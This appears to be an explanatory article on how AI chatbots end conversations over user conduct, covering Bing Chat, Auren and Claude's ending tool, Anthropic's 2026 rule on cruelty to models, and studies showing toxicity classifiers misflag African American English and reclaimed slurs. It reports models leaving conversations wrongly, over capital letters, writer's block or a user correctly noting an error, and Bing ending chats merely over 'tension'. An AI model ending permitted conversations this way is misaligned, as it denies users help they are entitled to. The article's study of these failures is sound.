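# Bias in automated conduct detection when AI agents can end conversations

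## How AI systems come to end conversations over a user's conduct

Some AI chatbots can end a conversation because of the user's behavior. Either the chatbot or a separate program judges the user's messages, and if it finds them bad enough, the user can't send any more in that chat. In some products, the user also loses access temporarily or loses the account. Microsoft's search engine chatbot, Bing Chat, was ending conversations in 2023. Anthropic gave its Claude models a similar ability in August 2025. In November 2026, it introduced a rule against cruelty to its models, enforced mainly through that ability.

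Researchers have found for years that programs that detect abusive language flag harmless messages more often when the writer uses African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. The programs also flag harmless messages more often when they discuss identity or contain reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express solidarity or pride. If a chatbot acts on these flags, people who have done nothing wrong could lose their conversations, and some groups could lose them more often than others. How far this concern applies to a given product depends on what makes the chatbot stop, because a chatbot can end a conversation without an abuse detector.

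An AI system *disengages* when it ends, locks or withdraws from an interaction because of how the user behaved. In a refusal, by contrast, the system declines one request and the conversation continues. The two overlap, but Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave language models the option to leave and found cases where a model left without refusing the request. A disengagement is a *wrongful ending* when the user's conduct did not break the rule the system was enforcing.

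### The parts of the system

A user might ask a chatbot for the same spreadsheet formula three times, get three wrong answers, and then type that the chatbot is garbage. To end the chat over that message, the system has to assess the user's conduct, compare the assessment with a rule, and carry out the response the rule prescribes.

The judgment often comes from a *conduct classifier*, a program that scores or labels a user's messages as abusive, hateful or otherwise unacceptable. A typical classifier learns from thousands of hand-labeled examples and gives each new message a score between 0 and 1. Some developers use a *guard model* for the same job, which is a language model trained to check messages to or from another model against a safety policy. A classifier that receives only the latest message cannot take account of earlier parts of the exchange, such as three wrong answers from the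 AI.

The rule turns the judgment into a decision. For a classifier, the simplest rule is a *threshold*, the score above which its output counts as a flag. A *strike rule* acts only after a set number of flags, so that one outburst does not end the chat. The system may respond by warning the user, closing the chat, blocking the user for hours or days, or suspending the account, and it can escalate through these steps in order. A mistaken judgment harms the user much more if it leads to a suspension than if it leads to a warning.

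A language model that judges the user directly usually produces no score. It follows a written instruction, such as to leave only as a last resort, and the conversations it ends depend on how it interprets that instruction. An engineer can raise a classifier's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 and count how many conversations are still flagged. To make a language model more or less strict, the developer has to rewrite its instructions or train it further, then test it again to see which conversations it now ends.

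### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages in a day, and careful human readers would judge that 200 of them break the rule against abuse. A classifier scores all 10,000. The table shows how many messages it flags at each of two thresholds. The figures are invented.

| | All messages | Flagged at threshold 0.5 | Flagged at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 200 | 160 | 100 |
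| Acceptable | 9,800 | 196 | 49 |
| Total | 10,000 | 356 | 149 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier wrongly flags. At the lower threshold it is 196 out of 9,800, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that break the rule, here 160 out of 356, or 45%. More than half of the flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate because acceptable messages far outnumber abusive ones.

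Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the false positive rate to 0.5% and raises precision to 67%, but the classifier then misses 100 of the 200 abusive messages instead of 40. Analysts can calculate the same measures for whole conversations, which is often more useful when the system responds by ending the conversation.

An overall false positive rate can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 1,800 of the acceptable messages come from speakers of AAE, and 90 of those are flagged at the lower threshold, a false positive rate of 5%. The other 8,000 acceptable messages then account for the remaining 106 wrong flags, a rate of 1.3%. The rule does not mention dialect, but it wrongly flags acceptable messages from AAE speakers at nearly four times the rate of the others. When a rule puts a greater burden on a group without mentioning that group, the effect is known as *disparate impact*.

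### What sets off an ending

In the simplest setup, a classifier runs alongside the chatbot, and the surrounding software closes the chat whenever the classifier's output meets a set rule, regardless of how the chatbot is handling the conversation. Every wrongful ending in this setup starts with a classifier error, so research on biased abuse detectors applies almost directly. If the classifier resembles those researchers have tested, its errors will affect the same groups of people.

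The developer can instead leave the decision to the language model. Usually the developer provides a tool, which is a command that the model issues by writing it in a fixed format. The model receives a short description of the tool along with the conversation. It can issue the command at any turn, and the surrounding software then locks the chat. Ensign and colleagues also tried letting the model leave by writing an agreed string of characters, and having the software insert a temporary message asking the model whether it wanted to leave. The method considerably affected how often models left, and estimates for real conversations range from 0.06% to 7% depending on the model and the method.

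A system of this type needs no abuse detector, and a wrongful ending comes from the model itself misreading a person. It is reasonable to suspect that the model shares a bias measured in a detector, because language models learn from human writing and human raters shape their later training. But the detector's bias is not evidence that the model has it, and confirming the suspicion requires testing the model.

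In a hybrid system, a classifier flags conversations, and either the language model, which receives the flag as an extra note, or the employees who handle accounts decide what to do. This review can catch wrong flags, but it may not reduce the disparity between groups, because the flags determine whose conversations are reviewed. If reviewers reject nine in ten wrong flags regardless of who wrote the message, wrongful endings fall by 90% for every group, but a group that was wrongly flagged four times as often as another still has its conversations wrongly ended four times as often.

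One product can use several of these arrangements at once, and the trigger does not determine how severe the response is. For example, a classifier's flag can lead only to a warning, while a model's own decision can lock a user out permanently.

### Bing Chat and Auren

Bing Chat could end conversations in two ways. According to a Microsoft support page cited by Ensign and colleagues, a conversation ended when an automated classifier was triggered. The model could also end a conversation under its instructions, copies of which circulated online. One passage told it to stop responding and end the conversation if it was in "confrontation, stress, or tension with the user". Another told the model, there called Sydney, to "disengage gracefully" when adversarial behavior was detected, but did not specify whether the model or another program would detect it.

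These instructions cover much more than abuse. A person upset about a canceled flight may well be in tension with a chatbot that cannot help, and so may a person who politely keeps correcting a wrong date. If Bing Chat ended those conversations, it was following its rule, so the endings were not wrongful in the strict sense, but the rule itself was at fault. When a company reports that its system enforces a policy accurately, that accuracy does not protect users if the policy is too broad.

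Users complained that Bing Chat ended conversations too often. One titled a thread on Microsoft's community forum "Bing keeps ending my conversation for no freaking reason". Ensign and colleagues think the feature probably served mainly to avoid controversial output from the model. On that reading, chats ended because of what the chatbot might write next, and the user's conduct was often irrelevant. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Forum complaints don't show how often chats were ended, or whether the users who lost their chats wrote differently from those who kept them.

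Auren/Seren, a subscription service for personal growth that runs on Claude, left the decision to the language model and gave it a much heavier sanction. According to Ensign and colleagues, the model could block a user from all chats for as long as it chose, even permanently. It tended to block users permanently only for abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service, though the source for this is a post on X about behavior in testing. Ensign and colleagues cite the graduated blocks as one way to make leaving less all-or-nothing, since they grow longer only with repeated or very serious infractions. They also suggest a milder variant in which the chat stays open but the model can choose not to reply until the user changes the subject or tone.

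In August 2025, Ensign and colleagues listed Bing Chat, Auren/Seren and Claude as products that had ended conversations over a user's conduct. Companies have released many chatbots since then, so the list doesn't show which others have the feature in late 2026.

### Claude's ending tool

On August 15, 2025, Anthropic announced that two Claude models could end a rare subset of conversations in its consumer chat apps (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations*, 2025). Its main motive was AI welfare, the idea that AI systems may have interests that people ought to consider. Anthropic wrote that it was highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status and that it wanted to take precautions with little downside in case it does. It also said the feature was relevant to alignment and safeguards more broadly.

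Tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 had suggested the design. Anthropic's staff examined the model's self-reported preferences and its behavior, and found a consistent aversion to harmful tasks, such as requests for sexual content involving minors or for information that would enable large-scale violence. They also described a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. When the model could end simulated conversations, it tended to end the harmful ones. Most of this behavior appeared when users persisted with harmful requests or abuse after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect the conversation. The feature therefore covers both abuse and persistent harmful requests, so a count of all endings alone would not show how many involved abusive language.

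Anthropic allows Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed and no hope of a productive exchange remains, or when the user explicitly asks it to. Claude is not to use the ability where users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Ensign and colleagues report the text that accompanied the tool, from an image posted on X in July 2025. That text ruled out the tool in cases of potential self-harm, suicide, mental health crisis or violent harm, which is wider than "imminent risk". It also required an explicit warning before Claude ended a conversation. If the user had asked for the ending, Claude had to confirm that the user understood it was permanent.

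An ending has fairly little effect on the user. The person cannot send new messages in that conversation, but the account's other conversations stay open and a new chat can begin at once. The user can also edit an earlier message in the closed conversation and continue from there on a new branch, which Anthropic allows so that people do not lose long-running conversations. Anyone surprised by an ending can send feedback through the thumbs buttons or a feedback form, but Anthropic did not promise in its announcement that anybody would review the individual decision.

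In this published design, the conditions for ending a conversation are instructions to the model, and no toxicity classifier is involved. Anthropic writes of what happens "when Claude chooses to end a conversation". The company does use classifiers elsewhere, including one listed in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that detects new child sexual abuse material. A classifier could also play an undisclosed part in ending chats, but there is no public evidence that one does. Findings that abuse detectors misjudge AAE or reclaimed slurs therefore do not show that Claude ends conversations unfairly, but they are a reason to test whether it does.

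Outsiders can't easily tell how often Claude uses the tool. Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice it, even when discussing highly controversial subjects. A reporter for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to provoke the model into ending a conversation, but it kept chatting. This one attempt is consistent with a high threshold for ending conversations, but it gives little basis for judging whether the threshold is equally high for every way of speaking.

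The threshold for ending a conversation is a compromise between the risk of ending one wrongly and the risk of leaving a model in an abusive one. Ensign and colleagues found that other models left conversations when users wrote in capital letters, talked about writer's block or correctly pointed out an error, and they cite Claude's tool as an example of how to curb such premature exits. They add that allowing models to leave only as a last resort may exclude some cases in which leaving is important. Harm to the model from a prolonged abusive conversation is a reason to have the tool only if models have interests. In The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, flatly denies that AI systems feel or suffer. The report also quotes Jackson Stakeman, a manager at an AI services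 firm, who regards the question of consciousness as a trap and thinks a rule is justified simply because AI systems reflect what people put into them.

### The 2026 usage policy

The ending tool was a product feature until the autumn of 2026, when it became the means of enforcing a written rule. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, announced revised terms for everyone who uses the company's models, effective November 12. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The clause comes last in a list that also covers bullying individuals, non-consensual intimate images and glorifying cruelty to animals.

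Anthropic's announcement limits the prohibition to extreme cases, in which users repeatedly act cruelly "with no discernible purpose". According to the passage quoted in SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026), it does not cover common forms of user frustration, pushback, dark creative themes, or model testing and research. It therefore would not apply to the user with the broken spreadsheet formula, or to a novelist who writes a scene in which someone torments a robot. The policy itself has only a single line, which neither lists these exemptions nor defines "needless", so someone who had not read the announcement would have to guess at both.

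Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether the hostility is real, whether it has gone on long enough to count as sustained, and whether it serves some purpose. An insult can be a joke between friends, a test of the model or a line of dialogue, and a slur can be a term of affection. A classifier that scores single messages is poorly suited to making these judgments. A language model with access to the whole conversation is more likely to get them right, which is an argument for Anthropic's choice, but its accuracy depends on how well it interprets the way that user talks.

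Anthropic wrote that "Claude's ability to end these interactions will remain the primary enforcement mechanism," according to The Express Tribune. The company said the rule matched a step it had already taken, since Claude models could by then end rare conversations with persistently abusive users on Claude.ai, its chat service, and in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Anthropic, the policy also binds developers and businesses that build on its models, as well as the end users of those products. A customer who insults a shop's Claude-based assistant therefore falls under the clause, but the announcement promises the ability to end conversations only on Claude.ai and in Claude Code.

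The word "primary" also leaves room for other means. Sood (2026) points out in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the new wording does not explicitly mention bans, but the clause is part of a policy with general penalties. Anthropic states that its Safeguards Team runs detection and monitoring to enforce the policy, and that the company may warn users it suspects of a violation or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Anthropic states no exception for the clause on cruelty. It does specify that encountering a real-time safeguard, which blocks or limits certain outputs, is not in itself a sign that the user has broken the policy.

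Anthropic's current usage policy sets a lower bar for action than the version it replaced. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a page on a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves the spring 2026 version, under which Anthropic would act if it learned that a user had violated the policy. Now it may act if it suspects that a user may have done so. The new text also adds warnings to the list of penalties, so the change may partly reflect a wish to step in earlier and more gently. It is unknown whether Anthropic's practice has also changed.

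A hybrid trigger could enter through this account-level route, since detection software can raise a flag and the Safeguards Team can act on the account. Neither the August 2025 announcement nor the policy describes any link between that process and Claude's ending tool, so it is not clear whether a string of ended chats would count against an account. Losing an account would affect a user much more than losing a chat, which can be replaced in seconds. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Those bans came before the clause on cruelty and cover violations of every kind.

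## Why detectors mistake dialect for abuse

Much of the bias against African American English (AAE) comes from the hand-labeled messages used to train conduct classifiers. Most of the research showing this dates from 2019 to 2022 and used classifiers trained on Twitter posts. Developers now have larger models, so the percentages from those years describe old systems. The studies still help explain how the error arises, and tests from 2025 and 2026 found the same error in some detectors that anyone can download.

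Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, list several rules of AAE. "I be at the office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then, and "I been knowing that" means the speaker has known it for a long time. "Finna", from "fixing to", marks something about to happen. Several negatives in one sentence express a single negative. AAE differs by region and generation, as other varieties do.

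Some ordinary constructions in African American English (AAE) use words that other Americans consider rude. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran both sentences through Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. The AAE sentence scored 95% and the other scored 6%.

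### From keyword search to biased score

By one estimate, abuse makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the type, so labeling random tweets would spend most of the budget on harmless ones. Researchers who build datasets therefore search for tweets that contain suspicious words. For a widely used dataset published in 2017, Thomas Davidson and his coauthors began with terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech vocabulary. Some of the terms that appeared most often on Twitter were common among speakers of African American English (AAE). The search therefore brought in too many AAE tweets, as Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber acknowledged in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). It also favored AAE tweets that contained a suspicious word over the many that did not. Annotators labeled 77% of the dataset's 24,783 tweets as offensive.

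In 2018, Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues published a second dataset, which was meant to be closer to ordinary Twitter. They started with a random sample but then added tweets that contained Hatebase terms and had a negative tone.

Paid online workers labeled both datasets. They read each tweet on its own, without knowing who had written it or to whom. Davidson's team had told its workers to judge the whole tweet and its likely context, not particular words, but a single tweet offers little context. A reader unfamiliar with AAE could easily mistake a greeting between friends for an insult.

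Sap and colleagues measured the correlation between dialect and labels, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 dataset and 0.36 with "abusive" in the 2018 dataset. The 2017 dataset also had a separate, more serious label for hate speech, which had a slightly negative correlation with AAE (−0.06), so annotators were placing AAE mostly in the milder category.

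The keyword search could have picked out AAE tweets that really were more offensive, so these correlations do not show that the labels were wrong. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which separate groups of online workers rated the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group read only the text, another was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and the last was told the author's likely race. Workers who had only the text said in 42.5% of their ratings that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% among those told the dialect and 30.1% among those told the race. Workers told the likely race were also less likely to find the tweets offensive themselves (18.0%, against 26.9% with the text alone), but knowing the dialect made no reliable difference to that answer.

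The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the author. It is weaker evidence about which label is right, because workers read in the added instructions that certain words are harmless in AAE. Some may have followed that hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white.

Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Hiring experts may not solve the problem. One classifier that Davidson and colleagues tested was trained on a dataset labeled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and it still flagged tweets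 in AAE-like language as sexist twice as often as other tweets.

The classifier then learns from these labels. A simple classifier gives each word a weight and scores a message by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose 200 training tweets contain "finna" and annotators labeled 150 of them offensive, mostly because of a swear word in the same tweet. The classifier has only the words and the labels, so it may give "finna" a positive weight because the word helps predict the label. "Finna make dinner" then gets a higher score than "about to make dinner". If the swear words predict the labels well enough by themselves, "finna" may get a weight of zero.

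Sap and colleagues inspected the weights of simple classifiers and found that the strongest predictors of "hateful" in the 2018 dataset were the n-word spelled with a final -a and its plural. AAE speakers often use this reclaimed slur, discussed in the next section, without hostility. A simple classifier trained on that dataset would label many tweets hateful just for containing the word.

### The gap in the 2019 studies

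Tweets do not come with a dialect label, so most of these studies rely on a program that Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. They matched tweets with location data to census figures on race and ethnicity in the neighborhoods where people posted them. The program learned which words were typical of each population, and it estimates how closely a new tweet matches each population's language. Researchers usually count a tweet as AAE if the estimate for Black-aligned language is above 80%. They call tweets that match the language of white neighborhoods "white-aligned".

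Sap and colleagues trained one classifier on each of the two datasets and tested it on held-out tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier trained on the 2017 data labeled 46.3% of AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2018 data wrongly labeled 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

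The 46.3% may include some AAE tweets that were not harmless, although it is often read as the false positive rate for harmless ones. Hate speech had its own label, so a tweet that annotators called hateful and the classifier called offensive would also seem to count as a mistake. A system that ends chats would probably treat both labels as abuse, so its rate of wrongful flags on the same tweets could be lower.

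A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the classifier trained on the 2017 data worked better for AAE speakers, because it correctly classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned tweets. But annotators had labeled most of the AAE tweets in the dataset offensive, so a classifier that flagged nearly all of them would usually agree with the labels. The errors on white-aligned tweets also tended to go in the other direction, since the classifier was more likely to pass an offensive tweet as harmless.

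Sap and colleagues next applied the classifiers to tweets collected for other purposes. In Blodgett's collection of 56 million tweets, the classifier trained on the 2017 data gave AAE tweets an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. They also used tweets from 374 Black and 3,184 white users who had stated their race in a survey. The average probability was 20.0% for Black users and 13.5% for white users. A smaller gap makes sense because many Black users tweet in AAE only some of the time or not at all.

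Davidson and colleagues tested whether the bias was limited to one or two datasets by training a simple classifier on each of five: the two already described, one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, Waseem's later version with activists as annotators, and one by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. They then selected Twitter users whose language was consistently Black-aligned or white-aligned, which gave them 1.1 million tweets from the first group and 14.5 million from the second.

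Davidson and colleagues compared the groups using the bootstrap. They drew 1,000 tweets at random from each group, recorded the share that a classifier put in each category, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average share is the estimate for that group, and the spread across the draws shows how much of a difference could be due to chance. The table gives the main results for all tweets. Its last two columns give the ratios when they compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, either the n-word ending in -a or "bitch".

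| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word | Ratio, "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson (2017) | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson (2017) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
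| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

Across all tweets, every classifier flagged Black-aligned language more often for at least one kind of abuse. The only label clearly applied less often to Black-aligned language was racism in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier rarely used for either group. Nobody had checked which tweets were really abusive, so these figures are not false positive rates.

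Comparing only tweets that contain the same keyword shrinks most of the gaps and reverses a few, so much of the original difference comes from how often each group uses certain words. The n-word ending in -a appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. The classifier trained on Davidson's 2017 data labeled almost all tweets containing it hateful or offensive, regardless of group. Because the word is more common in Black-aligned tweets, treating it the same way for both groups still flags a much larger share of them.

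### Profanity, spelling and grammar

Swearing might seem to explain the whole gap. If AAE speakers on Twitter swear more, a detector of rude language would flag them more often even if it had no bias against the dialect itself. Those flags could still be wrong, because swearing isn't always abusive. But the cause of the gap affects which messages are at risk. If swearing is the only cause, an AAE speaker who never swears at a chatbot faces little added risk of being flagged.

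Harris and colleagues tested this with BERT, a more capable type of language model than the 2019 classifiers. They trained it separately on the 2017 and 2018 datasets. From 50,000 tweets that were very likely AAE, they took about 6,000 that contained swear words and used a program to replace those words with milder ones of similar meaning. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 96.2% of the original tweets offensive and 64.1% of the edited ones. For the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset, the share labeled abusive fell from 67.8% to 51.0%, and the share labeled hate speech fell from 27.9% to 5.5%.

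Swear words thus had a large effect, but most of the edited tweets still got flagged, partly because the editing was imperfect. When the team checked 50 of the edited tweets by hand, 78% had lost every swear word and kept their meaning. The classifiers also flagged some clean edits, such as "Nah you my man bruh", which one labeled offensive and the other labeled abusive.

In *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023) repeated the experiment. Censored tweets again got fewer flags, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement words. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

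Harris and colleagues also looked for four features of AAE grammar, including the habitual "be" and multiple negatives. The first classifier labeled 28.5% of all the AAE tweets offensive, and between 25.4% and 28.7% of the tweets with each feature. The researchers concluded that these features had little effect by themselves.

The comparison can't show whether detectors penalize the dialect as a whole, because every tweet in it was already likely to be AAE and such a penalty would raise all of the figures together. The researchers also identified AAE grammar by searching for fixed phrases such as "they be", which misses much of it, and the smallest category had only 138 tweets. A better test would compare AAE sentences with their standard English equivalents, as Harris and colleagues suggested.

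Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, came closer to that. In one example without swearing, Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, gave "I can't forget you" a score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76. In a larger analysis, they counted AAE expressions from a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries and controlled for swearing, parts of speech and other features of the text. Perspective's scores still rose with the number of AAE expressions, and removing every passage with a swear word did not significantly change the results.

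They also accounted for differences in topic by looking for pairs of sentences that were close in meaning but had scores at opposite extremes. In interview transcripts, the sentence with the worse score contained more AAE expressions in 77% of pairs and fewer in 12%. In YouTube film reviews, the figures were 48% and 37%. These figures combine results from toxicity tools and tools that rate how negative a text is, and the test for similar meaning was loose.

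The dictionary is also an imprecise marker of AAE. White interviewees from Ohio used its expressions about as often per sentence as Black interviewees did, which means many of its entries must be common outside AAE. Together, the studies suggest that profanity explains much but not all of the gap on Twitter, and that spelling and other vocabulary probably contribute. The role of grammar is still uncertain.

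### The limits of inferred dialect and of Twitter

Blodgett's program infers dialect from words and can be wrong. People who are not Black sometimes use AAE, and many speakers switch between dialects. Harris and colleagues add that some tweets may be clumsy imitations of AAE by outsiders.

Random mistakes of this kind would tend to mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller. More seriously, the program may identify AAE by some of the same words that the classifiers use to identify abuse. A rude tweet in another variety could then end up in the AAE group and inflate the gap. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) examined apparent errors on AAE tweets and found that some were toxic tweets in other varieties that the dialect program had misidentified.

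It is unlikely to account for everything, though. Sap and colleagues recalculated their correlations many times, each time leaving out all tweets that contained one particular word, and almost all the correlations held up. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the 2018 dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the n-word ending in -a. The survey of people who stated their own race gives independent support because it does not use the program. But nobody labeled the respondents' tweets for abuse, so the comparison assumes that Black and white authors are equally likely to write something offensive.

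In 2022, Harris and colleagues pointed out that the field had no dataset of posts by Black AAE speakers with reliable labels for hate speech. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) still draws on Blodgett's collection and warns that language from social media may not represent spoken, formal or other written AAE.

Findings from Twitter may apply less well to chats with an assistant, because people on Twitter joke with friends and perform for an audience, and they may write differently to a machine. Resende and colleagues found that the bias extended beyond Twitter but was weaker by some measures. On YouTube reviews, for example, the bias mattered less when only Perspective scores above 0.55 counted as toxic. The Twitter studies do resemble a chat system whose classifier receives only the latest message, because their annotators and classifiers also judged tweets without context.

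### Newer tests and other kinds of English

Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, again found bias against AAE in both labels and BERT-based models. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model trained on online comments from a Jigsaw competition. Across 10,000 tweets per group, its average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The typical AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets raised the average. Ghimire treated all 20,000 tweets as harmless without checking them, and the model's developers now recommend a successor.

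The most detailed recent evidence comes from prompts that people give to image generators. These are closer to chat messages than tweets are, because the writer is addressing an AI system. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite the same harmless prompts in five varieties of English. They ran the results through NSFW-T, an open filter that blocks unsafe prompts. The false positive rates were:

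| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% |
| African American English | 32.4% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% |
| Indian English | 15.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% |

One prompt described a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. Its score rose from 0.07 in standard English to 0.69 in AAE, though neither version contained an insult or a sexual reference. To check whether the filter was just reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals, on a similarity measure, about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos barely changed the false positive rate.

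This design avoids having to infer dialect, but no native speaker wrote or checked the prompts. A language model's imitation of AAE may be exaggerated or stereotyped, so the gap could be larger or smaller for real users. The results for Indian and Jamaican English show that a filter can be biased against some nonstandard varieties and not others.

Kim and colleagues found that the bias can also arise when the training data contains no dialect. They trained a small language model only on prompts in standard English, and its false positive rates for the five other varieties differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The training data contained no AAE, so annotators could not have misjudged it, and it was not overrepresented among offensive examples as it was in the Twitter datasets. A developer who leaves dialect out to avoid those problems can still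 end up with a biased detector.

Most work on dialect concerns the United States. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that English hate speech datasets heavily overrepresent tweets from the US and the UK relative to the number of English speakers elsewhere. *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that detectors built on American data fail to generalize to English dialects such as Nigeria's. These detectors could miss hate speech as well as wrongly flag posts. People in different countries also disagree about what counts as hate. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the US labeled 1,580 posts, and the labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of them.

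There appears to be no published test of abuse detectors on text by people who write English as a second language. The nearest evidence concerns detectors of AI-written text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reported that these detectors mistook essays by non-native writers for AI output, because the writers used a narrower range of words and the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI. Abuse detectors do not look for predictable wording, so the finding does not carry over directly. It also dated quickly, as the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), from a company that sells a competing detector, gives a false positive rate of 0% on the same 91 essays.

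OpenAI's Moderation API has a clearer link to chatbots than the other detectors here, since *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes it as ChatGPT's hate speech filter. When Kim and colleagues tested it, it flagged 0.2% of harmless prompts in standard English and 0.1% in AAE, so AAE speakers were not at a disadvantage. It caught somewhat fewer harmful prompts in AAE (27%) than in standard English (30%). This is good evidence that a detector need not be biased against AAE. But the harmless prompts described everyday scenes, and the filter flagged almost none of them, so this was not a hard test. Messages from a user who swears at a wrong answer, or greets a chatbot as a friend, would be a harder one. Reclaimed slurs are harder still. In the audit *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), current moderation models agreed with human judges about them at close to chance level, and often below it.

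## Reclaimed slurs and discussion of identity

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a stranger shouted a homophobic slur at her on the train, and she repeats the word. A detector that reacts mainly to the slur will flag her message, even though she is describing abuse.

Many harmless messages contain slurs or the names of groups that abusers target. A gay man may greet a friend with a reclaimed slur. Someone asking for advice may write "I am a gay man". Victims quote what an attacker called them, and people who argue against abuse often repeat the phrase they object to. The wording of most of these messages shows that the writer means no harm. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge, because the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from anyone else, and a short text often doesn't show who wrote it.

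### How one word can dominate a score

Jigsaw, the company behind Perspective, found the problem in one of its early classifiers. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Jigsaw had trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters labeled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion.

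The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a held-out sample of the same data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. These figures imply that about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation gives about 19% for "transgender" and 6% for "heterosexual".

A classifier can pick up this bias even if raters label every comment correctly. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how Jigsaw's team checked the accuracy of the raters' labels for Perspective, but users still found that it wrongly flagged comments with identity terms. A second audit traced the problem to the mix of comments in the training data, where most comments that named a race, religion or gender were toxic. With African American English, part of the problem was instead that raters misread harmless tweets.

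In another example, from Jigsaw slides, a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. A simple classifier that adds up word weights could produce that score. It converts the total *x* into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−x), and because most comments are harmless, it starts from a total of −3, which gives a score of 0.05. If "gay" and "lesbian" together add 4.5 and the other words add nothing, the total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The other words would have to contribute −1.5 to bring the score down to 0.5, but words such as "starts" and "today" have weights near zero because they are about as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones.

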